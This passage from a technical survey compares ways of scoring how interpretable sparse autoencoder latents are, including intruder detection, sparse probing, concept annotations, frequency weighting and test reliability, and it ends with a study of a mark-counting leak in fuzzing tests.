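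Neither prediction held for the 3,700 latents Paulo and Belrose tested with Llama 3.1 70B. With four texts from the top decile and an intruder from the bottom decile, the model identified the intruder 51% of the time. With weak texts and a strong intruder, it did so only about 13% of the time, which is worse than guessing. They conclude that most latents can't be simple on/off concepts with a single meaning. They don't see clear evidence of graded concepts either, though they think some latents probably represent them.

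The asymmetry could arise if strong activations resemble one another and weak ones are a mixture. The invented latent fires strongly on tuning string instruments and weakly on adjusting other devices. A text about focusing a telescope stands out among four about violins and guitars. But when one text about a violin is mixed with four about a telescope, a scale, a thermostat and a camera, the violin text may be the clearest case of adjusting something, and a judge would pick one of the others as the odd one out. This would explain an accuracy below 20%, but Paulo and Belrose did not test this explanation.

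### Embeddings as a cheaper judge

Intruder detection still needs a large language model for every answer. Example embedding scoring replaces it with a small model that turns texts into vectors. It compares a new text $q$ with $N$ texts $E^+$ that activate the latent and $N$ texts $E^-$ that don't:

$$\Delta(q) = \frac{1}{N}\left(\sum_{e \in E^+}\cos(q,e) - \sum_{e \in E^-}\cos(q,e)\right)$$

The score is an AUROC, so it is high if $\Delta$ is usually larger for new texts that activate the latent than for new texts that don't.

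In the first version of the paper, this score agreed much less well with people's intruder scores than a language model's intruder scores did, with a correlation of 0.48 compared with 0.84. Paulo and Belrose suspected that an ordinary embedding model doesn't understand the marks around the firing tokens and so compares the texts as wholes. For the published version they fine-tuned an embedding model with 400 million parameters on marked examples from about 300 latents of another SAE-like model. The correlations with people's intruder scores were then:

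| Test | Correlation |
|---|---:|
| Example embedding, fine-tuned | 0.78 |
| Fuzzing | 0.77 |
| Intruder detection by a language model | 0.75 |
| Detection | 0.48 |
| Example embedding, not fine-tuned | 0.42 |

The fine-tuned model is therefore about as good a substitute for people as a large language model, and it costs much less. It still depends partly on written explanations, because Paulo and Belrose trained it only on latents whose explanations had scored above 0.7 in both fuzzing and detection. Part of the agreement may also come from the marked tokens that fuzzing and the intruder test both use. Detection doesn't mark tokens, and detection scores agree much less with people's judgments.

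### Why a random intruder doesn't test narrowness

Easy negatives are still a problem without a written explanation. In a TopK SAE with $k = 32$, every token activates 32 latents, so requiring the intruder to activate some other latent excludes almost nothing, and the intruder is usually about an unrelated subject.

One latent might fire on every "stop", and another on "stop" only after "don't" or "can't". For either latent, four of the texts have "stop" marked, and the fifth is an unrelated text with a random word marked. The intruder is easy to find, so both latents score close to 100%.

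The intruder that would separate them is a text that contains "stop" but doesn't activate the narrower latent, such as one about a bus stop. The word has to be marked there too, because otherwise the mark gives the answer away. No such intruder exists for the broader latent, which fires on every "stop". For the narrower one, the test now shows whether people can see what limits it:

| The latent fires on | Accuracy with a random intruder | Accuracy with "stop" marked in the intruder |
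|---|---:|---:|
| "stop" after "don't" or "can't" | 100% | 100% if the judge notices the context, 20% if not |
| An arbitrary tenth of all "stop" tokens | 100% | 20% |

The latent in the second row has gaps that follow no rule, yet it gets a perfect score on the standard test. The same goes for the latent in Chanin and colleagues' study that fires on words starting with S but not on "short", because its activating texts all fit the pattern and the intruder will hardly ever contain "short".

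Such intruders can come from a text search for the marked tokens or from texts that activate a neighbouring latent. These sources can also supply near-miss negatives, and they don't require an explanation. Paulo and Belrose's intruders from other deciles are harder to spot than random ones, but they can't serve this purpose because the latent fires on them.

As latents get narrower, their activating texts become more alike, which should make random intruders easier to spot. A wider dictionary could therefore score higher even if many of its latents had arbitrary gaps. Paulo and Belrose didn't compare widths, so the size of this effect is unknown.

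### Concepts chosen in advance

Evaluators can also start from a list of concepts that the dictionary should contain and use labelled texts to look for latents that match them. This can reveal gaps, because the texts include cases where a latent should fire but doesn't.

Gao and colleagues collected 61 classification tasks with yes-or-no labels, on properties such as sentiment and language. For each task they trained a separate logistic classifier on every latent and kept the lowest loss:

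$$\min_{i,w,b}\; -\mathbb{E}\big[\,y\log\sigma(wz_i+b) + (1-y)\log\big(1-\sigma(wz_i+b)\big)\big]$$

Here $y$ is the label (1 or 0), $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $z_i$ is the value of latent $i$ before TopK selects the largest ones. If half the texts have the property, always predicting a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of $\ln 2$, about 0.69. Because the classifier uses $z_i$ from before selection, a latent can do well on texts where it almost fires, so this test is more lenient than one based on whether the latent fires.

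On GPT-2 Small, wider dictionaries generally had a lower loss. Raising $k$ lowered the loss at first and then increased it. The best latents also did much better than single entries of the residual stream. For GPT-4, the loss fell throughout SAE training, although SAE training didn't use the labels. Gao and colleagues call the measure quite noisy and warn that it depends on strong assumptions about which features are natural.

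Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, use a similar test called sparse probing. Their 35 tasks include identifying professions from short biographies, product categories from reviews, and the languages of parliamentary speeches and computer code. For each task, they average each latent's activations over each text, pick the $k$ latents whose averages differ most between positive and negative texts, and train a classifier on those. (Here $k$ is the number of latents the classifier uses, not the number active on a token.) They focus on $k = 1$.

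The negatives here are harder than random text because they are biographies of people in other professions. A latent that fires on any biography can't distinguish one profession from another.

Karvonen and colleagues found little difference between widths of 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000, with all scores in a narrow range. This may be partly because the concepts tested, such as French text and product reviews, are common enough for a small dictionary to cover them all, so the extra latents in a wider one would not help. With one latent per task, the 35 tasks also use at most 35 of about 65,000 latents, or 0.05%, so the results are weak evidence about the typical latent.

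### The grain of the list

A list of concepts also fixes how finely a dictionary is supposed to divide the world. Suppose, as an invented example, that half the texts in a task are about sport, with ten sports equally common. A small dictionary has one latent that fires on all of them. In a wider one it has split into ten latents, each of which fires on every text about one sport and on nothing else. People would find any of these eleven latents perfectly clear, and all eleven would get full marks for finding a random intruder. But the classifier's accuracy would be very different:

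| Latents the classifier may use | One latent for sport | Ten latents, one per sport |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | 100% | 55% |
| 2 | 100% | 60% |
| 5 | 100% | 75% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% |

With only the tennis latent, the classifier recognises the texts about tennis, which are a tenth of the sports texts, and has to treat the rest as not about sport. Its loss is 0.66, barely better than guessing. If the task were instead to tell tennis from other sports, the wider dictionary would do it perfectly, while the single sport latent would be no help.

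A wider SAE can therefore score better on one kind of test and worse on the other without either test being wrong. In SAEBench, as width increased from 4,000 to 65,000 latents, scores for written explanations rose for every type of SAE, but absorption generally got worse. Most SAEs also did worse on spurious correlation removal, which tests whether a few latents contain all of a concept.

To measure spurious correlation removal, Karvonen and colleagues train a classifier to tell professors from nurses on biographies in which all the professors are men and all the nurses are women. They then set the 20 latents most closely related to gender to zero and test the classifier on a balanced set. If gender has split into many latents, zeroing 20 may not remove it. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that feature splitting causes the decline with width, and note that Matryoshka SAEs, which keep general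 latents alongside specific ones, mostly improved instead. This evidence is suggestive at best, because *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) found the metric too unreliable for evaluating SAEs.

Labels for medical images can be coarser than the latents. In *Med-SegLens*, Ahmed, Mohammed and Asilian Bidgoli (2026) trained SAEs on models that outline brain tumours in MRI scans. The scans have labels for three tumour regions, but each region had several latents, which differed in location, depth in the brain, or whether the tumour tissue was diffuse or compact. A test that allowed one latent per label would count this as a failure, although a doctor might well care about the distinctions. Ahmed and colleagues compared three dictionary sizes and preferred the middle one, because the smallest had broader latents and the largest split them too finely and left many dead. They based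 this choice on reconstruction and dead latents as well as interpretability, so it doesn't show which size best matches medical concepts.

### Matching several latents to one concept

If splitting is the only problem, letting several latents represent one concept should solve it. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) did this in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* for SAEs on two image models, CLIP and DINOv2. They used one dataset of bird photographs with 312 annotated attributes, such as a striped breast, and another of everyday scenes with labels for 80 kinds of object.

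Their method builds a small group of latents for each concept:

1. Choose the latent that best matches the images with the concept, counting a false positive as worse than a miss.
2. Set aside the images that this latent has covered, and choose the latent that best matches the remaining ones.
3. Treat the group as active on an image if any of its latents is, and calculate the group's F1 score for the concept.
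4. Keep adding latents until the F1 score stops improving or the group has three.

Suppose 100 images show a striped breast. Latent A fires on 60 of them and on no other images. B fires on 35 of the remaining 40 and on 5 images without a striped breast. C fires on all 100 but also on 150 others. A is the best single latent, with an F1 score of 0.75. A and B together cover 95 of the 100 images with 5 false positives, for an F1 score of 0.95. Adding C would lower the score to about 0.56, so the group includes only A and B.

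A larger dictionary can score higher without having learned more, because it has more latents that might match a concept by chance. Klotz and colleagues found that even an untrained SAE scored higher as they made it larger, so they subtract the score of an untrained SAE of the same size. Chance matches could also explain some of the improvement with width that Gao and colleagues found, since their measure too takes the best of all latents.

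A match may still be accidental in another way. In one case, the latent matched to "sports ball" responded to tennis scenes, with or without a visible ball. To check for this, Klotz and colleagues had an image generator change one thing in a picture, for example turning a bird's plain breast spotted or removing an umbrella from a street. If $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ is the average change in how often the matched group fires for an added attribute, and $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$ the same for a removed one, the score is

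$$\Delta_{\text{add}} - \Delta_{\text{rem}}.$$

If the group for "spotted" fires on 20% of the pictures before the edit and 70% after it, and the group for "plain" drops from 60% to 30%, the score is $0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8$. The evaluation used 2,933 edited pairs of bird pictures and 2,534 of everyday scenes. The edits to the everyday scenes only removed objects.

Groups of latents matched the annotations better than single latents did for every type of SAE. The best dictionary size varied, as these results for CLIP show:

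| Type of SAE | Best size for matching, birds | Response to edits, birds | Response to edits, everyday scenes |
|---|---:|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 512 | Similar to matching | Falls after 512–1,024 |
| Matryoshka | 256 | Similar to matching | Best at 2,048 |
| TopK | 2,048 | Peaks early, then falls sharply | Falls after 512–1,024 |
| JumpReLU | 4,096 | Roughly stable | Falls only at 4,096 |

Klotz and colleagues conclude that moderate dictionary sizes offer the best trade-off between matching the annotations and responding correctly to edits. The JumpReLU results on the bird pictures give the clearest sign that the specificity of the annotated concepts matters. As the dictionary grew, groups of latents mostly matched the annotations better, while single latents gradually matched them worse, as one would expect if concepts were splitting across several latents.

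Splitting might also explain why some larger dictionaries respond less well to edits. A latent for spotted breasts in thrushes could match the annotations on real photographs but not activate when the generator adds spots to a different species. Overfitting is another possible explanation, at least for the bird pictures, where the reconstruction error of BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs increased with size.

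The advantage of moderate sizes may not hold for language models. The largest dictionary tested had only 4,096 latents, and all but the smallest dictionaries in SAEBench have more. The result also depends on the image model. With DINOv2, the decline at large sizes was milder, and Matryoshka SAEs responded best to edits of bird pictures at the largest sizes.

The annotations can be too fine as well as too coarse. For "orange upperparts", three of the four most strongly activating images counted as errors because the birds were orange underneath. The latents had apparently learned the colour but not its position. A dictionary can thus score lower because its latents are broader or narrower than the annotations, and the "moderate" size that does best depends partly on how specific the annotations are.

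Artificial data avoid this difficulty because the list contains every true feature at the right level of specificity. On such data, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that Matryoshka SAEs matched the true features best despite poor reconstruction, and that the type of SAE with the best reconstruction matched them poorly. They compared types of SAE at only one width, so the result doesn't show which width is best.

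Allowing groups of latents has its own drawback, because it stops penalising artefacts as well as useful splits. A "starts with S" latent that misses "short" is no longer penalised for that word once the "short" latent joins its group. Large groups are also hard to interpret. When Klotz and colleagues allowed up to 20 latents per group for one TopK SAE, half of the bird attributes needed five or fewer, but a few needed over ten. They take this as a sign that the SAE had not properly learned those few attributes.

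## Which latents are counted when dictionaries are compared

A dictionary's score is usually an average over some of its latents. Evaluators must decide which latents have enough data to be worth scoring and how much weight to give each one. Wider dictionaries contain more latents that rarely activate, so either decision can create or hide a difference in score between widths.

### Rare latents drop out

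The expected number of examples for a latent is its firing frequency times the number of tokens searched. With 16.8 million latents and an L0 of 32, the average latent fires on about two tokens in a million, which gives about four examples in 2 million tokens. Tian and colleagues searched 2 million tokens and needed 15 examples per latent. If firings were independent, only about one latent in 50,000 with this frequency would reach 15. Real firings cluster, so a few more might reach it, but most of their examples would come from one or two documents.

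Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, used a higher threshold, requiring a latent to fire in at least 80 sequences. Their typical sample has 1,600 sequences of 16 tokens, so a latent must fire in at least one sequence out of 20, or at least 3,100 times per million tokens. Some of the SAEs they trained have 65,536 latents and an L0 of about 50. The average latent in such an SAE fires about 760 times per million tokens, so it wouldn't qualify.

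The amount of text also affects which latents look dead. Zhang and Wang found that almost every latent fired at least once in 122,000 tokens. When they instead counted a latent as dead if it fired on fewer than one token in 1,000, the average share of dead latents ranged from 19% to 50% across SAE families. The average latent in the SAE just described would also count as dead, because it fires less often than that.

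Tian and colleagues' exclusions in Gemma Scope rose steadily with width:

| Width | Latents excluded |
|---|---:|
| 65,000 | 51% |
| 131,000 | 59% |
| 262,000 | 67% |
| 524,000 | 73% |
| 1 million | 79% |

Rarity is probably not the main reason latents were excluded. Tian and colleagues also dropped latents that fired on fewer than 90% of their own shortened snippets, and the exclusion rates they report are for this second requirement. In their million-latent SAE with an L0 of 107, the average latent fires about 200 times in 2 million tokens, well above the minimum of 15, although many latents fire far less often. Exclusion rates also depend on the type of SAE. Among SAEs with 65,000 latents on Gemma-2-2B, they ranged from 25% for one type to 50% for Matryoshka SAEs.

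Some latents are rare only in the text that the evaluator chose. Paulo and colleagues examined one SAE with 131,000 latents and another with 16,000. A cutoff of 200 firings in 10 million tokens would remove 30% of the latents from the larger SAE and about 10% from the smaller one. With text closer to the training data, it would remove half as many from the larger SAE. The share of the larger SAE's latents that never fired also fell from 15% to 5% when the model read 1,024 tokens at a time, the length used in training, instead of 256.

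### How a filter bends a trend

A filter removes more latents from the wider dictionary. This makes the wider dictionary look better than it should if the removed latents would have scored worse than the rest, and worse than it should if they would have scored better.

Among the latents that Tian and colleagues kept, mean sensitivity fell from about 0.93 at a width of 65,000 to 0.86 at a million. If the excluded latents had a mean sensitivity of 0.5 at both widths, the averages over all latents would be 0.71 and 0.58, a decline of 13 points instead of 7. The decline would disappear only if the excluded latents had a mean sensitivity of about 0.98 at both widths, higher than that of the latents that passed. This seems unlikely, since many excluded latents failed to fire even on shortened versions of their own examples. The filter has therefore probably made the decline look smaller than it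 is, unless the excluded latents differ a lot between the two widths.

A fixed minimum can also completely hide a difference between dictionaries. In the simplest model by Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, a wider dictionary keeps the old latents unchanged and adds rarer ones. If all the new latents fall below the minimum, the evaluation scores the same latents for both dictionaries, so width appears to have no effect, however good or bad the new latents are.

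Tian and colleagues reweighted the latents by firing frequency, but this can't restore those the filter removed. They acknowledge that their sample favours common latents, and probably simple ones that don't depend on long contexts.

Searching more text would help. At a constant L0, going from 65,000 to a million latents makes the average latent fire about 16 times less often, so finding as many examples of it would require searching 32 million tokens instead of 2 million.

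### Average latent or average firing

Most evaluations give every latent they score the same weight. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in 2025 that this can mislead, because an uninterpretable latent does more harm if it fires often. They recommend also reporting an average weighted by firing frequency,

$$\bar{s}_{\text{freq}} = \frac{\sum_j p_j s_j}{\sum_j p_j},$$

where $s_j$ is the interpretability score of latent $j$ and $p_j$ its firing frequency. This is the expected score of a firing picked at random, whereas the uniform average is the expected score of a latent picked at random.

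They illustrate the difference with a deliberately bad SAE that has $M$ latents for activations with $N$ dimensions. $N$ of the latents reconstruct the activations completely but are uninterpretable, and each of the other $M-N$ fires on one specific pair of consecutive tokens. Suppose that $M$ is 131,000 and $N$ is 4,000, and that the uninterpretable latents fire on every token and score 0, while the others score 1. The uniform average is then 0.97. The weighted average is below 0.0003, because each token completes only one pair, so at most one interpretable latent fires on it alongside the 4,000 uninterpretable ones.

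The usual L0 penalty depends only on the sum of the firing frequencies, so one latent that fires on half of all tokens adds as much to the penalty as 500 latents that each fire on one token in 1,000. Smith and colleagues added a term that grows with the square of the firing frequency, to discourage latents that fire on more than about 10% of tokens. They compared the result with other SAEs of the same width, 131,000 latents.

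Averages that weighted every latent equally showed no clear pattern. With frequency weighting, nearly all SAEs became less interpretable as L0 rose, but those with the new penalty became more interpretable again at high L0. Smith and colleagues have no good explanation for this reversal. In the SAEs whose latents they grouped by frequency, latents that fired more often tended to have lower interpretability scores. They don't conclude that the new penalty is better. It may just divide a frequent latent into several rarer ones that are equally hard to interpret, and some frequent latents may represent something real that nobody can describe yet.

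The choice of average can also determine the result of a comparison between widths. In this invented example, each token activates two latents in each SAE. One is a general latent with an activation of 3, and the other is one of several equally common narrow latents, each with an activation of 1 when it fires. The last row weights each latent by its average share of the total activation on a token.

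| | SAE with 3 latents | SAE with 11 latents |
|---|---:|---:|
| Score of the general latent | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Number of narrow latents | 2 | 10 |
| Score of each narrow latent | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Uniform average | 0.67 | 0.85 |
| Average weighted by firing frequency | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Average weighted by share of activation | 0.63 | 0.45 |

The wider SAE scores much higher on the uniform average but lower on both weighted averages. If each of its narrow latents split into ten that were just as clear, the uniform average would rise further, to 0.89, while the weighted averages would stay the same. A reader would find the latents active on any given token no clearer than before.

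Whether to weight an average by how often each latent is active depends on its purpose. A weighted average is the better guide for someone who wants to know what is active on a particular prompt, because they will mostly meet frequent latents. It is less useful to someone searching the dictionary for a rare concept, who needs rare latents to be clear, because rare latents barely affect a weighted average.

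### Weighting by share of activation

Zhang and Wang weight latents by what they call dominance. The dominance of latent $j$ on a token $x$ is its share of the total activation, and its mean dominance is the average over tokens:

$$\rho_j(x) = \frac{z_j(x)}{\sum_i z_i(x)}, \qquad \bar{\rho}_j = \mathbb{E}_x[\rho_j(x)]$$

A few latents can account for a large share of the activation. In the median SAE examined, the ten latents that fired most often made up 7.8% of the activation on a token. A uniform sample of 100 latents from a dictionary of 131,000 has less than a 1% chance of including any of these ten.

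Randomly sampled test texts can also miss a rare latent's firings entirely. Zhang and Wang imagine a latent that fires on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, about 0.01% of all tokens. A random set of 100 snippets with 32 tokens each has a 73% chance of containing no firings. A scorer that always predicts "does not fire" is then right every time, even if the explanation leaves out Los Angeles. For a latent that fires on nearly every token, the sample lacks negatives instead. Paulo and colleagues' detection test avoids the lack of firings by drawing activating snippets separately.

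Zhang and Wang's own test, dominance-aware monosemanticity evaluation (DAME), asks for a ranking instead of a yes-or-no answer. (A monosemantic latent is one that responds to a single concept.)

1. Estimate the mean dominance of every latent, drop those that fire in fewer than 80 sequences, divide the rest into four equal groups by dominance, and sample 20 latents from each group.
2. For each latent, show a language model the 20 sequences with the highest activations, but not the activation values. Ask for an explanation of at most 15 words, so that it can't list many unrelated triggers.
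3. Sort the remaining sequences into groups with high, medium and low activations.
4. Give the model the explanation and one sequence from each group, and have it rank the three by activation. Repeat this 20 times.
5. Score the latent by the share of rankings that are exactly right. Guessing gives 17%.
6. Report the average for each dominance group separately, or combine the scores into one average weighted by $\bar{\rho}_j$.

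Across more than 600 SAEs, the most dominant quarter of latents scored 61.8% on average and the rest scored 64.1%. The difference is small but fairly consistent, since the dominant quarter did worse in 65% of the SAEs. It was largest for BatchTopK and TopK SAEs, at five to six points. It was absent for JumpReLU and Gated SAEs, the latter of which decide whether a latent fires separately from how strongly it fires. On the GPT-2 Small SAEs, the dominant latents did better by 2.7 points.

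Zhang and Wang suspect that the Gated and JumpReLU SAEs are exceptions only because they weren't sparse enough. The median Gated SAE had more active latents per token than the activations have dimensions, so no latent could be very dominant. On artificial data with known concepts, where Zhang and Wang controlled sparsity directly, dominant latents matched a single concept significantly less well in 71 of 105 SAEs, including all 15 JumpReLU SAEs.

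The ranking test may be harder for frequent latents. Part of the description suggests that the medium group consists of the 20 sequences ranked just below the high group. For a latent that fires in 1,000 sequences, the two groups would then have nearly the same activations, and ranking them would be impossible even with a perfect explanation. This can't fully explain the difference, because the difference persisted when Zhang and Wang compared latents with similar firing frequencies, and because the artificial data didn't involve a language model.

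A gap of 2.3 points won't change many rankings by itself, but the gap is much larger for some SAEs. These are the averages for two types of SAE on Pythia-160M:

| Type of SAE | Most dominant quarter | Other three quarters | Uniform average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| BatchTopK | 57.3% | 67.1% | 64.7% |
| Gated | 62.4% | 63.5% | 63.3% |

BatchTopK has a higher average than Gated when all latents are weighted equally. According to Zhang and Wang, the top quarter of latents typically accounts for over half of the total activation. If that quarter gets at least half of the weight, the BatchTopK average falls to 62.2% or lower, which is below the Gated average however the Gated latents are weighted.

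Dominant latents are also more redundant. Zhang and Wang call two latents redundant if their decoder directions have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In the median SAE, latents in the most dominant quarter had 1.64 times as many such near-duplicates as the average active latent. In one redundant pair from a TopK SAE, one latent fires on "the" and the other on possessives such as "whose". They fired 316 and 57 times in a sample but only 7 times together, yet adding either direction to the model's activations changed its output in a similar way. A uniform average counts such a pair twice, while a dominance-weighted average weights each latent by its own share.

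Dominance is an imperfect measure of importance because a large activation may not have a large effect on the model's output. It is also partly arbitrary unless all decoder directions have the same length, because doubling a latent's activation and halving the length of its decoder direction raises its dominance without changing the reconstruction.

The minimum of 80 sequences also limits what can be concluded about width. Even the least dominant quarter contains only latents that fire on at least 0.3% of tokens in the typical sample. The test therefore compares common latents with very common ones, and most of the latents that a dictionary gains when it grows to a million would not meet the minimum.

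### A frequency band that changed the answer

*Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) shows how much can depend on the range of frequencies. Jedryszek and Crook studied an SAE with 2,048 latents for Boltz-1, a model that predicts protein structure. They asked whether stable latents, those whose decoder directions reappear when the SAE is retrained from a different random start, are easier to interpret. If so, one could save money by testing only those.

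The first comparison, between the most and least stable latents matched by how often they fire, showed no difference in interpretability. The matching had put both groups in a high-frequency range where almost no latent was clearly interpretable, which left little room for a difference. The second comparison used 150 latents sampled between the 20th and 60th percentiles of firing frequency, of which 141 remained after screening. For each latent, a language model had to pick the odd one out of five stretches of protein, and the latent passed if the model was right at least half of the time. Of the 17 stable latents, 9 passed (53%), compared with 8 of the other 124 (6%).

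Jedryszek and Crook point out that they chose this range, the 20th to 60th percentiles of frequency, knowing that stability seemed to help there. In an earlier, separate test that checked latents from 21 layers against known properties of proteins, stable latents were 1.97 times as likely as the average latent to match one in this range, but only 1.47 times as likely across all frequencies. The size of the effect in the second sample is therefore probably not typical of the whole dictionary.

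The result also depended on whether percentiles were computed across all layers or within each layer. Across all layers, stability gave almost no advantage between the 60th and 80th percentiles, with a ratio of 1.08. Within each layer, the ratio in that range was about 1.45. The two methods put different latents in the same percentile band because layers differ in how often their latents fire.

Dictionary width also affects how often latents fire. At a constant L0, the average latent in a million-latent dictionary fires about a sixteenth as often as the average latent in a 65,000-latent dictionary. Matching latents by firing-frequency percentile therefore pairs rarer latents from the wider dictionary with more common ones from the narrower one, but matching them by firing frequency itself leaves out many latents that only the wider dictionary has.

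## How much of a score comes from the way the test was built

Paulo and colleagues found that a Gemma Scope SAE with 131,000 latents scored 0.03 higher on fuzzing than one with 16,000. This gap might come from the latents, but scores also depend on the corpus, the snippets sampled from it, the explainer and the scorer. Interpreting the gap requires knowing how much these choices change a score and whether they affect both SAEs equally.

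### Repeating the test on the same latents

To measure this, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, scored the same latents repeatedly, changing one part of the test at a time:

- the corpus (the Pile, the C4 collection of web text, Wikipedia or GitHub code)
- the sample of snippets (five draws of ten from each latent's 100 strongest)
- the explainer (Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini)
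- the wording of the explanation (the original or one of three paraphrases)

One study used up to 267 latents at a time from each of two SAEs, one with 16,384 latents on Pythia-160M and one with 65,536 on Apertus-8B. Besides simulation, detection and fuzzing scores, it calculated purity, which is high if a latent is most active on the texts that express the concept in its description.

Their main measure of stability is the intraclass correlation coefficient,

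$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}},$$

where $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is the variance of the latents' long-run average scores and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance of a single latent's score when the test is repeated. If the long-run averages have a standard deviation of 0.1 and each latent's score varies around its own average by another 0.1, the ICC is 0.5. Van der Ben and colleagues call values below 0.5 poor and values of at least 0.75 good. The estimate can be slightly negative if the latents' averages differ even less than noise alone would make them differ.

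The first number in each cell is for Pythia-160M and the second for Apertus-8B:

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Sample of snippets | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

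Except in fuzzing, rewording an explanation affects the score little, while the choice of texts affects it a lot. A low value for the corpus may reflect a real difference, since some latents may be easier to explain on Wikipedia than on code. That reason doesn't apply to the sample of snippets. When van der Ben and colleagues compared the ten highest-scoring Pythia latents from two draws of snippets, the lists shared on average fewer than one latent for simulation, detection and purity, and about two for fuzzing. Choosing the "most interpretable" latents from a single run is therefore mostly random.

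The explanations are not the main source of this noise. In all five draws, one Pythia latent got almost the same explanation, about algebraic equations and variable assignments. But its simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73, while its detection score was 0.65 every time.

The ICC can be low even when scores change less than this. Within a draw, the Pythia latents' detection scores had a standard deviation of only about 0.06, so small changes were enough to reorder them.

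Some of the instability in simulation also looks like a fault in the set-up rather than ordinary sampling noise. The mean scores in the five draws were 0.21, 0.27, 0.52, 0.08 and −0.12 on Pythia-160M, and 0.15, 0.21, 0.46, 0.09 and −0.13 on Apertus-8B. If the snippets had been drawn independently for each of the more than 200 Pythia latents, the mean should have varied by only about 0.02. It varied by up to 0.65, and the pattern was nearly the same in two unrelated models, so something about each draw must have shifted all the latents together. Such a shift counts as instability in the ICC for draws, even though it doesn't change the order of the latents. The top tens overlapped poorly, however, so the order was unstable too.

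Van der Ben and colleagues also compared these effects with the effect of the SAE's type (BatchTopK, Matryoshka or standard). The type accounted for 0% to 3% of the variance in seven of the eight combinations of model and metric. The exception was detection on Apertus-8B, for which the paper gives both 11% and 15%. For simulation on Pythia-160M, the sample accounted for 50% and the corpus for 38%. (These shares leave out the differences between latents.)

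A difference between SAEs can be real even if it accounts for a small share of the variance, because many of the same choices affect both SAEs when they are tested the same way. But which SAE looks better can depend on the metric. On Pythia-160M, the standard SAE had a higher mean simulation score than the Matryoshka SAE (0.76 to 0.60) but a lower mean detection score (0.66 to 0.68). Van der Ben and colleagues did not compare SAEs of different widths.

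### Why averages are steadier than single latents

David Chanin's audit of SAEBench, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, seems to suggest the opposite. Chanin ran SAEBench's explanation test, a form of detection, five times on a Gemma Scope SAE with 65,000 latents, using a different random seed each time. The scores averaged 0.839, with a standard deviation of 0.004.

The two results are compatible because each of Chanin's scores is itself an average over 1,000 latents. If $\sigma_{\text{latent}}$ is the standard deviation of the errors that differ from latent to latent and $\sigma_{\text{shared}}$ that of the errors that affect all latents alike, the variance of an average over $N$ latents is

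$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{s}) = \sigma^2_{\text{shared}} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{latent}}}{N}.$$

If the latents share no errors, a standard deviation of 0.004 for the average over 1,000 latents corresponds to $0.004 \times \sqrt{1000}$, or about 0.13, for a single latent. Some of this variation comes from using different latents in each run. When Chanin kept the same 1,000 latents, the standard deviation fell to 0.002, or about 0.06 for a single latent. The noise in van der Ben and colleagues' detection scores is similar, at about 0.05 per latent between draws on Pythia-160M. These estimates are rough because five runs don't determine a standard deviation precisely.

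Averaging over more latents doesn't reduce the errors they share. In van der Ben and colleagues' study, the mean detection score for Pythia-160M was 0.655 on the Pile and 0.688 on code. Chanin's five runs all used the same pipeline, so they don't include differences of this kind. They show that one pipeline gives repeatable averages, but scores from two papers that use different pipelines may still not be comparable.

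Even small differences in score between SAEs of different widths can be reliable if the same pipeline is used for both. Chanin calculates that if each SAE is scored once, a difference of 0.016 is significant at the 95% level. On the same test, with five runs each, a Gemma Scope SAE with 16,000 latents averaged 0.820, 0.019 below the one with 65,000. This gap is more than eight times its standard error, so the wider SAE does score higher, but the reason is less certain. The two SAEs may also differ in L0, and more specific latents are easier to tell apart from random text. A gap of this size could therefore arise even if the wider SAE's explanations were less precise.

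The test is less useful for choosing between similar SAEs. Chanin trained Matryoshka SAEs with four values of one setting, three times each, and scored them repeatedly during training. The setting explained only 16% of the variance in explanation scores, while 72% came from differences between checkpoints of the same training run. The best-scoring value also depended on the random seed.

### Answering without reading the explanation

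A repeatable score can still reflect something other than the explanation. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) searched fuzzing runs stored on Neuronpedia for clues that give away the answers. A typical run has 20 snippets that activate the latent and five that don't. Each snippet has some tokens marked, and the scorer judges whether the marked tokens match the explanation.

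The program that builds the test marks tokens in two ways. In an activating snippet, it marks every token whose activation is at least 30% of the highest in that snippet. In each of the other snippets, it has no activations to use, so it marks as many tokens as are active in the average activating snippet, rounded up. That average counts weakly active tokens, which the first rule leaves unmarked.

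Suppose a latent fires at 8 on "stop" and at 1 on "don't" in "please don't stop now". Only "stop" gets a mark, because 1 is less than 30% of 8. But the number of marks on a non-activating snippet depends on how many tokens are active in the activating snippets, including weak ones like "don't". If the other activating snippets are similar, a non-activating snippet gets two marks. Anyone could then answer "yes" to one mark and "no" to two without knowing the explanation. In one real run, all 20 activating snippets had one mark and all five non-activating snippets had two, so this rule got every answer right.

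Across 1,001 runs on 500 GPT-2 Small latents, counting marks gave a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models used as scorers. This rule requires knowing how many marks the non-activating snippets have. A version that uses only the marks in a run reached 0.902 on another 500 latents, where the scorers reached 0.844. The stored runs don't record which tokens were marked, so Chen reconstructed the marks with a fixed version of the software, which also reproduced the order of the snippets in every run.

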